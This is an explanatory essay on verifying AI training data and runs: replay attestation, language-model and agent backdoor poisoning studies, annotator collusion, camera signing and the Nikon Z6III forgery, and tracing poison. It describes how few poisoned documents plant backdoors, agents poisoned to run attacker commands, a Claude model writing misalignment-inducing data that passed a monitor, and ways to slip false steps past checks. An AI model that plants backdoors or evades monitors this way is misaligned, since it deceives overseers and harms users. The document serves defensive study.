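Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, move the replay to the trainer's own machine and do it during training. Their system records every step of the run on what they call a tape, and a typical step goes like this:

1. An attesting program hashes the batch. It also records a short summary, or *sketch*, of the weights and a hash of the optimizer's state, which is the running information that the training method carries from step to step.
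2. The trainer updates the weights, and the program records a new sketch and a new hash.
3. A random draw that depends on everything recorded so far decides whether to replay the step. In the tests, this happened 1% of the time.
4. If the step is drawn, the program repeats it from the same starting point. It compares the sketch, the whole optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight.
5. The program signs the record and replaces its signing key, so that nobody can go back and sign a different version.

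The steps to replay are drawn after the trainer has recorded the run, so the trainer can't limit cheating to steps that won't be replayed. The end of each step must also match the start of the next, which prevents the trainer from inserting an undeclared step between them. As described, SciCheck lacks this check, so a trainer could submit segments from one run and the final model from another.

The program hashes a sketch of the weights so that it doesn't have to hash billions of them at every step. It computes the sketch by multiplying each table of weights by a fixed, much narrower table of random numbers. In the simplest case, a row has two weights, 3 and 5, and its sketch is their sum, 8. Changing one weight changes the sum, but raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 does not. If the sketch keeps *l* numbers for each row, an attacker has to change at least *l* + 1 weights in a row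 to alter the row without changing its sketch.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. It made training the largest model take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times as much memory. With 1% of training steps replayed, the system detected nearly all attacks that swapped, added or removed enough text to poison a model. But the attacks were spread evenly over the run, which makes them easier to catch.

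A simple formula illustrates why. If a replay always exposes a false step, and each step has a chance p of being replayed, the chance of catching at least one of k false steps is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 1%, this gives:

| False steps | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

Sharif cites research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise a language model. An attacker who spread them over 250 training steps, one per step, would be caught 92% of the time, but an attacker who put them all in a single batch would be caught only 1% of the time. The single-batch attack may not work, because later training might erode its effect. Liu and Sharma didn't test it.

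The bound that they prove is much weaker than the formula, because it allows for attackers who hide their changes from the sketch. It puts the chance of accepting a run with k false steps at no more than

(1 − p × g/N)ᵏ, plus a negligible term,

where N is the number of weights in the model and g is the smallest number that an attacker can change without affecting the sketch. Suppose g is 101 and N is 2.02 billion. An attacker who changes just those 101 weights in a step leaves the sketch as it was, and the replay compares only one other weight, which will almost never be one of the 101. The bound then guarantees a chance of only about one in four million of catching 500 such steps.

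Ordinary training on undeclared text changes far more weights than that, as well as the sketch and the optimizer state, so the simple formula is a better guide to that kind of cheating. Liu and Sharma also tried to alter a model's behaviour while keeping its sketch the same, and the sketch exposed every attempt. This result is encouraging, but they tested only one method of attack, on a model with 100 million weights.

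A trainer whose false run is rejected can also try again. Liu and Sharma estimate that it would take about 100 complete runs to get a false run accepted. But by the simple formula, a run with 100 false steps passes 37% of the time, so fewer than three attempts would be enough on average. Their protocol registers each attempt and counts an abandoned run as a failure. An auditor has to enforce that rule, because it does more to prevent retries than the cost of training does.

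### The program that has to be trusted

The trainer's machine performs the replays, so the scheme's security depends on the attesting program. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer controls the rest of the system, including the data, the memory and the training code, but can't imitate this program, extract its code or modify it unnoticed. They try to prevent such attacks with *white-box cryptography*, which scrambles a program so that its secret keys are hard to find even for someone who can read every instruction.

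White-box cryptography has a poor record. The paper cites a 2003 design that other researchers broke the following year. Liu and Sharma tested their own version by giving the AI model Kimi K3 the compiled program and asking it to produce a false record. It failed after eight hours. They acknowledge that this was not a professional security audit, and a determined company would have more time and better models.

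Their security proof assumes a stronger version, in which the attesting program proves cryptographically that it ran correctly. The figures of 1.19 and 1.11 come from the faster white-box version, so nobody has yet shown a single version with both the proven security and the measured speed. Protected hardware could be a compromise. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a design that keeps the weights and the checking program in the protected part of an ordinary processor. An unprotected GPU does the heavy calculations, and the checking program repeats a random selection of them.

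A valid tape still has to be compared with the signed data. For text, the tape contains a short hash of every run of consecutive tokens of a fixed length, including overlapping runs. An auditor with the signed dataset can split it into tokens the same way, compute the same hashes, and look for any on the tape that have no match. Liu and Sharma tested this only on language models. The city's photos would need a different method, because cropping and mirroring change them on every pass.

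The tape also doesn't show whether the starting weights were safe. If the company began with a model that already had a backdoor and then trained it only on the city's signed photos, every training step would be genuine. The city would need the publisher's signature on the starting model and a reason to trust that publisher.

The city's network is small enough that an auditor can avoid most of this machinery by retraining it. Even without tampering, two training runs that start from different random weights end with different weights, so an exact comparison requires the same starting weights, batch order and kind of hardware. If these are unavailable, the city can use the auditor's network instead of the company's.

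## Poison that is already there when the record is signed

A source attacker acts before anyone signs, so the poisoned data passes every check described so far. Raff and colleagues expected such an attacker to alter the content, corrupt the annotators, or both.

### Altered content, corrupt annotators, or both

Suppose a haulage company wants the city's network to mistake its trucks for cars, so that they escape a toll. It has no access to the city's computers, but anyone can drive past the microphones. For several weeks, it sends cars carrying a device that emits a faint, high tone through the junctions. The annotators correctly label these recordings "car". The company hopes the network will learn to associate the tone with cars, so that a truck carrying the device will be classified as a car.

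This is difficult because the network can already recognise a car by its engine noise and gains little from learning the tone. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with pictures. If the pictures are correctly labelled, a model can fit them using their natural features and ignore the trigger. A 2019 attack it cites avoided this problem by weakening those features. The haulage company could try the same thing by sending electric cars, which make little engine noise.

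Corrupt annotators have an easier task, since 48 wrong labels signed for a bribe do the same damage as the August edit.

An attacker who controls both the content and the label can make the trigger useful for predicting the label, so the model is more likely to learn it. Clarke and colleagues tried this on a small network that reads handwritten digits. They took 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, put a white patch in one corner, labelled them all as 7 and continued the network's training with them. Afterwards the network read almost any digit from 0 to 4 with a patch as a 7. The haulage company could get a similar result without using its cars by fitting the device to a few trucks and bribing an annotator to label them as cars, but it would then need an accomplice inside the project.

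### How few examples it takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, measured how many poisoned documents it takes to corrupt a language model in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They trained the larger models on far more text, up to 260 billion tokens. They added to each training set 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase.

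The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. It failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text and 0.0035% of the smallest's, a share more than 20 times larger, but the effect was much the same.

The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning when they taught a model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. They note that developers often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, although few people have studied how practical this would be.

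A fixed number of poisoned documents is hard to find in a large training set by reading samples. If all the documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest training set would contain about 155 million. Someone who read 10,000 of them, chosen at random, would have less than a 2% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and more useful attacks seem to need more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs meant to make an AI agent secretly use a tool when it saw a trigger. None succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common from about 1,000. Here too the share hardly mattered, since runs with slightly too few poisoned examples failed even when those examples made up almost half the data. However, Clarke and colleagues cite a 2023 study that suggests the share can matter. It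 tested attacks on preference data (people's judgements of which of two answers is better), and an attack meant to work on any request failed when less than about 5% of the data was poisoned.

Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the later stages that turn a language model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, did. They trained three models on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned, and then turned them into agents using only clean data. The poison was meant to make an agent run an attacker's command whenever a certain kind of file path appeared in a request. They gave the agent each test request 32 times and counted a success if it issued the command at least once:

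| Size of model | Requests on which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% |

The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so those tests did not reveal the backdoor. But poisoning 0.1% of the text took about 500,000 short documents, far more than 250. With a different trigger, which was harder to plant, the researchers cut the poison to 2,500 documents. The largest model then issued the command on 1.4% of requests containing the trigger, compared with 20% at the full amount. The 1.4% comes from a single training run, so it shows only that some effect remained.

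A source attacker may thus need hundreds of thousands of documents to plant a reliable backdoor in an agent, at least with the methods tried so far. An attacker who settles for occasional success needs far fewer. Larger models were also easier to poison in these tests, and nobody has published such an experiment at the size of today's leading models.

### Screening the data first

A curator should inspect data before signing it. Inspection catches careless attacks, but two results from autumn 2026 show how it can fail.

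In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told a Claude model to write training data that would make a small research model misbehave and would pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses. Claude was allowed repeated attempts against the monitor and eventually succeeded. A real attacker may not have repeated attempts, and the monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences. Still, a signed statement that a dataset passed screening shows only that that screen found nothing.

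Clarke and colleagues found that some poison takes effect only after somebody adds clean data. In their experiment with digits, they also tested the network on 5, 6, 8 and 9, which they had never poisoned. After training on the poison, the network classified 9.8% of these digits as a 7 when they had a patch. This rose to 60.5% after the researchers added 9,000 unpatched, correctly labelled pictures of the digits 0 to 4.

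The reason is that every poisoned picture labelled 7 shows a digit from 0 to 4 and also has a patch, so either feature could explain the label. The clean pictures rule out the digits, which leaves the patch. Language models behaved similarly. One model learned nothing noticeable from 5,000 poisoned examples meant to make it answer in German when a request contained a trigger. After the researchers mixed in 100,000 clean examples, it answered 72% of such requests in German.

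If a supplier delivers poison of this kind, the city could train a test network on the delivery, find nothing wrong, then sign the delivery and merge it with its own data. The city's own clean recordings would then activate the backdoor. Testing a network trained on the merged dataset is safer, but that test can find a backdoor only if it happens to include the trigger. The experiments used small models and poison that the researchers made themselves, so nobody knows how often this would happen by accident or with a large model.

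In the German experiment, the trigger was a person's name in the request, and the German answers disappeared when the researchers removed the names from all the examples. The researchers suggest removing or standardising anything that identifies a source, such as a template or tag, before mixing data from several sources, but they have not yet tested this as a defence. A curator can do this and still keep track of suppliers by storing their names in the signed records, outside the text that the model reads.

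### Several signed labels per clip

To guard against a corrupt annotator, the city can have three people label each clip, each with their own key, and use the label that at least two of them chose. Suppose a share p of the annotators is corrupt and the city picks three at random for each clip. The chance that at least two of the three are corrupt is

3p²(1 − p) + p³

With p = 5% and three labels per clip, the chance that corrupt annotators can mislabel a clip is 0.7%. The training set has about 182 trucks, so they could mislabel only one or two of them, compared with about nine if each clip had a single label. With five labels per clip, the chance falls to about 0.1%. Annotators would have to do three or five times as much listening.

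The formula already allows for corrupt annotators who agree on which wrong label to give, but it fails if they can also arrange to label the same clips. Suppose the city has 100 annotators, five of them corrupt. Three labels for each of 9,600 clips makes 28,800 labels, or 288 per person, so the five give 1,440 labels in total. If annotators can pick their own clips, as on some crowdsourcing sites, the five can work in pairs and outvote the honest annotator on 720 clips. That is 7.5% of the dataset, more than the 5% they would have controlled if each clip had only one label.

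| How the city collects labels | Share of clips that corrupt annotators can mislabel |
|---|---|
| One label per clip | 5% |
| Three labels, annotators picked at random | 0.7% |
| Five labels, annotators picked at random | 0.1% |
| Three labels, all from one company, when 5% of companies are corrupt | 5% |
| Three labels, and the corrupt annotators choose their clips | 7.5% |

The dataset has fewer than 260 trucks, so two colluders with 288 labels each could mark every truck as a car.

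Annotators can make the same mistake without conspiring. If all three use the same program to suggest labels and mostly accept its suggestions, whoever controls the program controls the majority vote. One person might also hold all three accounts and produce three valid signatures.

Signatures can make collusion harder. The city can sign the audio first and then pick the annotators using a number that nobody could have predicted, such as the next root from a public log. Each annotator can sign a hash of their label and a secret random number, then reveal the label and number only after all three have signed, so that nobody can copy another's answer. The city should also keep the signed labels that lost the vote, so that it can check whether the same two people repeatedly outvote a third on trucks.

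None of this helps against altered content. When the haulage company sends cars with its device past the microphone, three honest annotators will all write "car", and adding more annotators would not change the label.

### Signing inside the recording device

A city worried that people who handle its recordings might tamper with them can have the microphone or camera sign each file as it makes it. This removes the gap between collection and signing for the content, but not for the labels.

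The device needs a private key that its owner can't copy. Secure hardware keeps the key in a chip that creates signatures but never releases the key. Leica builds a dedicated chip into its cameras, according to The Phoblographer, while most other makers add signing through firmware, the camera's built-in software. Owners of Nikon's Z6III load a certificate from the company's online service, and Nikon tells them to delete it before they sell the camera.

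Several camera makers use the C2PA format. When a picture is taken, the camera signs its hash together with details such as the time, place, equipment and settings. The time comes from the camera's clock, which Canon warns may be wrong. Canon's system therefore adds timestamps from independent authorities.

A C2PA signature doesn't show whether the camera photographed a real scene or a picture of one. An attacker can generate an image of a truck, display it on a good screen and photograph the screen. The signature will be genuine, because the camera did take that photo. Sony describes a check for this in *Camera Authenticity Solution*. Its cameras record depth, and its service can report whether the subject was a three-dimensional object or a flat screen. For video, the service shows a depth map that changes as the clip plays, but one of the supported camcorders doesn't record depth, according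 to PetaPixel's *Sony's Camera Verify Website Now Supports Authenticated Video Sharing* (2026). A curator would have to know which camera model recorded each clip before relying on the depth check.

Depth measurements also don't rule out a staged scene. A real truck is three-dimensional, and a white sticker on its door could serve as a backdoor trigger. Staging a sound for the city's microphones is even easier, since an attacker can play a recording through a loudspeaker beside the road. Someone who can open the device may also be able to disconnect the sensor and feed in a signal from a computer. In each case, the device would still sign the data it received.

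Few existing pictures would pass such a check, so a curator who accepted only signed photos would have to exclude nearly every picture already on the web. According to Digital Camera World's *Sony launches new image authenticity proof service*, Sony opened its service to individual photographers only on 2 December 2026, for selected camera models, and the licence to sign costs American users $24.99 a year.

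### The flaw in Nikon's Z6III

Nikon added C2PA signing to the Z6III in August 2025. About a week later, the photographer Adam Horshack showed that the camera would sign pictures it hadn't taken. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) explains how. He put a memory card from a camera without a certificate into the Z6III, then used its multiple exposure mode to overlay a picture on the card with a black frame taken with the lens cap on. The camera signed the combined image as its own photo, and the image passed a public online check.

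PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that Horshack later got the camera to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying a plane. The signed image was an exact digital copy, made without a screen or lens. Nobody had stolen a key or broken the cryptography. The firmware treated a file from the card as if it came from the sensor, so a better chip for storing the key wouldn't have prevented the attack by itself.

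Nikon suspended the service and revoked all the certificates it had issued. It told owners that the credentials on their pictures could no longer serve as proof of origin. Revocation had two weaknesses:

- A camera kept its certificate until the owner next connected it to Nikon's service, so an owner who stayed offline could go on signing.
- The usual checking tools didn't look for revoked certificates unless the user told them to. With the default settings, they continued to accept the pug.

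The revocation also invalidated honest photographers' signatures. Timestamps can preserve signatures made before a key was stolen, but they couldn't help here because the flaw had existed since the service started, so any signed picture might have been forged. A dataset built from Z6III photos that September would have lost all its valid signatures at once. Curators who use device signatures should therefore turn on revocation checking, repeat the check before each training run, and record the camera model and firmware version for every file.

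### Tracing poison to its source

Even if the data was bad from the start, the records show who supplied each item and when, so the city can quickly find everything a bribed annotator signed. Annotators also know that every wrong label will carry their signature, which may discourage some of them from taking a bribe.

Often, though, the city will know only that its network misbehaves, and will have to work back to the data. One way is to look for the examples that push the model towards the bad behaviour. During training, each example changes the weights slightly in some direction. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) compares these directions to find training examples that make a language model less safe. Processing all 939,343 examples of one training set took about an hour on eight H100 GPUs. Many of the harmful examples looked innocent, and examples on quite different topics could push the model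 the same way, so reading the examples would not have been enough to find the harmful ones.

A list of suspicious examples is much more useful if each one has a signer. Suppose the method picks out 500 examples, and 400 of them come from a contractor who supplied 2% of the data. If the method had picked examples at random, only about ten would have come from that contractor. No single example would prove anything, but the total would justify a close look at the contractor.

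The other way is to retrain the network without some of the sources. If a thousand people contributed recordings and one of them is to blame, the city can train on the recordings from half of them, check whether the fault is still there, and keep halving the group that causes it. Ten rounds would identify the contributor, which is practical because the city's network is small. The method requires only that the city reliably know the source of every record.

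It can also lead investigators to blame the wrong person. In the digit experiment by Clarke and colleagues, the patch had its full effect only when the clean pictures were present. Suppose one contributor had supplied the 500 poisoned pictures and another the 9,000 clean ones. Removing the honest contributor's pictures would have cut the errors on unpoisoned digits from 60.5% to 9.8%, making that contributor look guilty. The halving method also fails if the attacker contributed under two names. If 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor and each name supplied 250, removing either name's documents will leave the backdoor in place.

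The city can use either method only after it has noticed the bad behaviour. Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents passed ordinary tests, and somebody who doesn't know the trigger may never see the behaviour they need to trace.

Data from the web is the hardest to trace. The collector signs the record, so it identifies the collector and the web address but not the page's author. An attacker who posts one comment on each of 250 websites would appear in the records as 250 different sources. The records would help a curator delete those pages once somebody had identified them, but probably wouldn't lead to the attacker. Signed records are most useful when the suppliers, such as employees or contractors with a legal agreement, sign under verified identities. Even then, someone with a stolen key could make an innocent supplier look guilty.

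### What it costs to go back

Once the city knows the source, it can remove that source's data and retrain the network. If four annotators shared the work equally, the bribed one labelled 2,400 clips. Deleting them might leave the network with too few examples, especially if that person labelled the night recordings. The city still has the audio, so someone else can relabel the clips. At 15 seconds a clip, this takes ten hours, and retraining a network of this size costs very little.

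Retraining a language model costs much more. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per weight for each token. For Souly and colleagues' 13-billion-weight model, this comes to about 14,000 hours on one H100 GPU running at 40% of its top speed, or $42,000 at $3 an hour. Training a leading company's model takes thousands of times as much computation.

Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and might be able to restart from one made before the poison arrived. C2PA recommends a signed record for each checkpoint that names the previous checkpoint and the data used since. Restarting works well if data arrives in batches. For example, if a contractor began supplying poisoned data in June, the developer can return to the May checkpoint and repeat only the later training.

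Restarting from the last checkpoint before the poison hardly helps if the developer shuffled all the data together before training, as is usual for the first and most expensive stage. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random, the first appears on average 0.4% of the way through the run, so the developer has to repeat nearly all of it. A developer who expects to have to remove a source could put the least trusted suppliers' data at the end of the run, but this changes what the model learns and makes it easier for those suppliers to predict when their data will be used.

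Further training on clean data would take less compute than starting again, but it doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, a backdoor that had made models switch to German slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. In the largest model that Hu and colleagues trained, the backdoor survived all the later clean stages almost unchanged, at 92.0% after the first and 92.7% after the last. A developer who tries this has to keep testing with the trigger, which requires knowing what it is.

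Going back to an earlier version doesn't undo what an attacker has already done with the backdoor. The city can work out the haulage company's unpaid tolls from old recordings, if it kept them, but retraining an agent can't undo a command it ran on somebody's computer. Going back also fails if the poison is older than the oldest version the developer kept.

Releasing a new version of a published model doesn't repair the copies that other people have already downloaded and adapted. Signed records that identify the model each copy was adapted from would at least let the owners find out that their copies are affected.

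Poison can persist after the poisoned model is replaced, because many developers train new models on text that older ones wrote. In the German experiment, a model instructed to answer only in German generated the poisoned examples, which were lists of numbers. The lists contained no German, yet a second model that started from the same weights learned from them to answer in German. So if a developer deletes a bad contractor's documents and retrains the first model, data which that model generated earlier may still carry the poison's influence. Nobody could identify those files by reading them, so each one needs a signed record of which version of which model wrote it.
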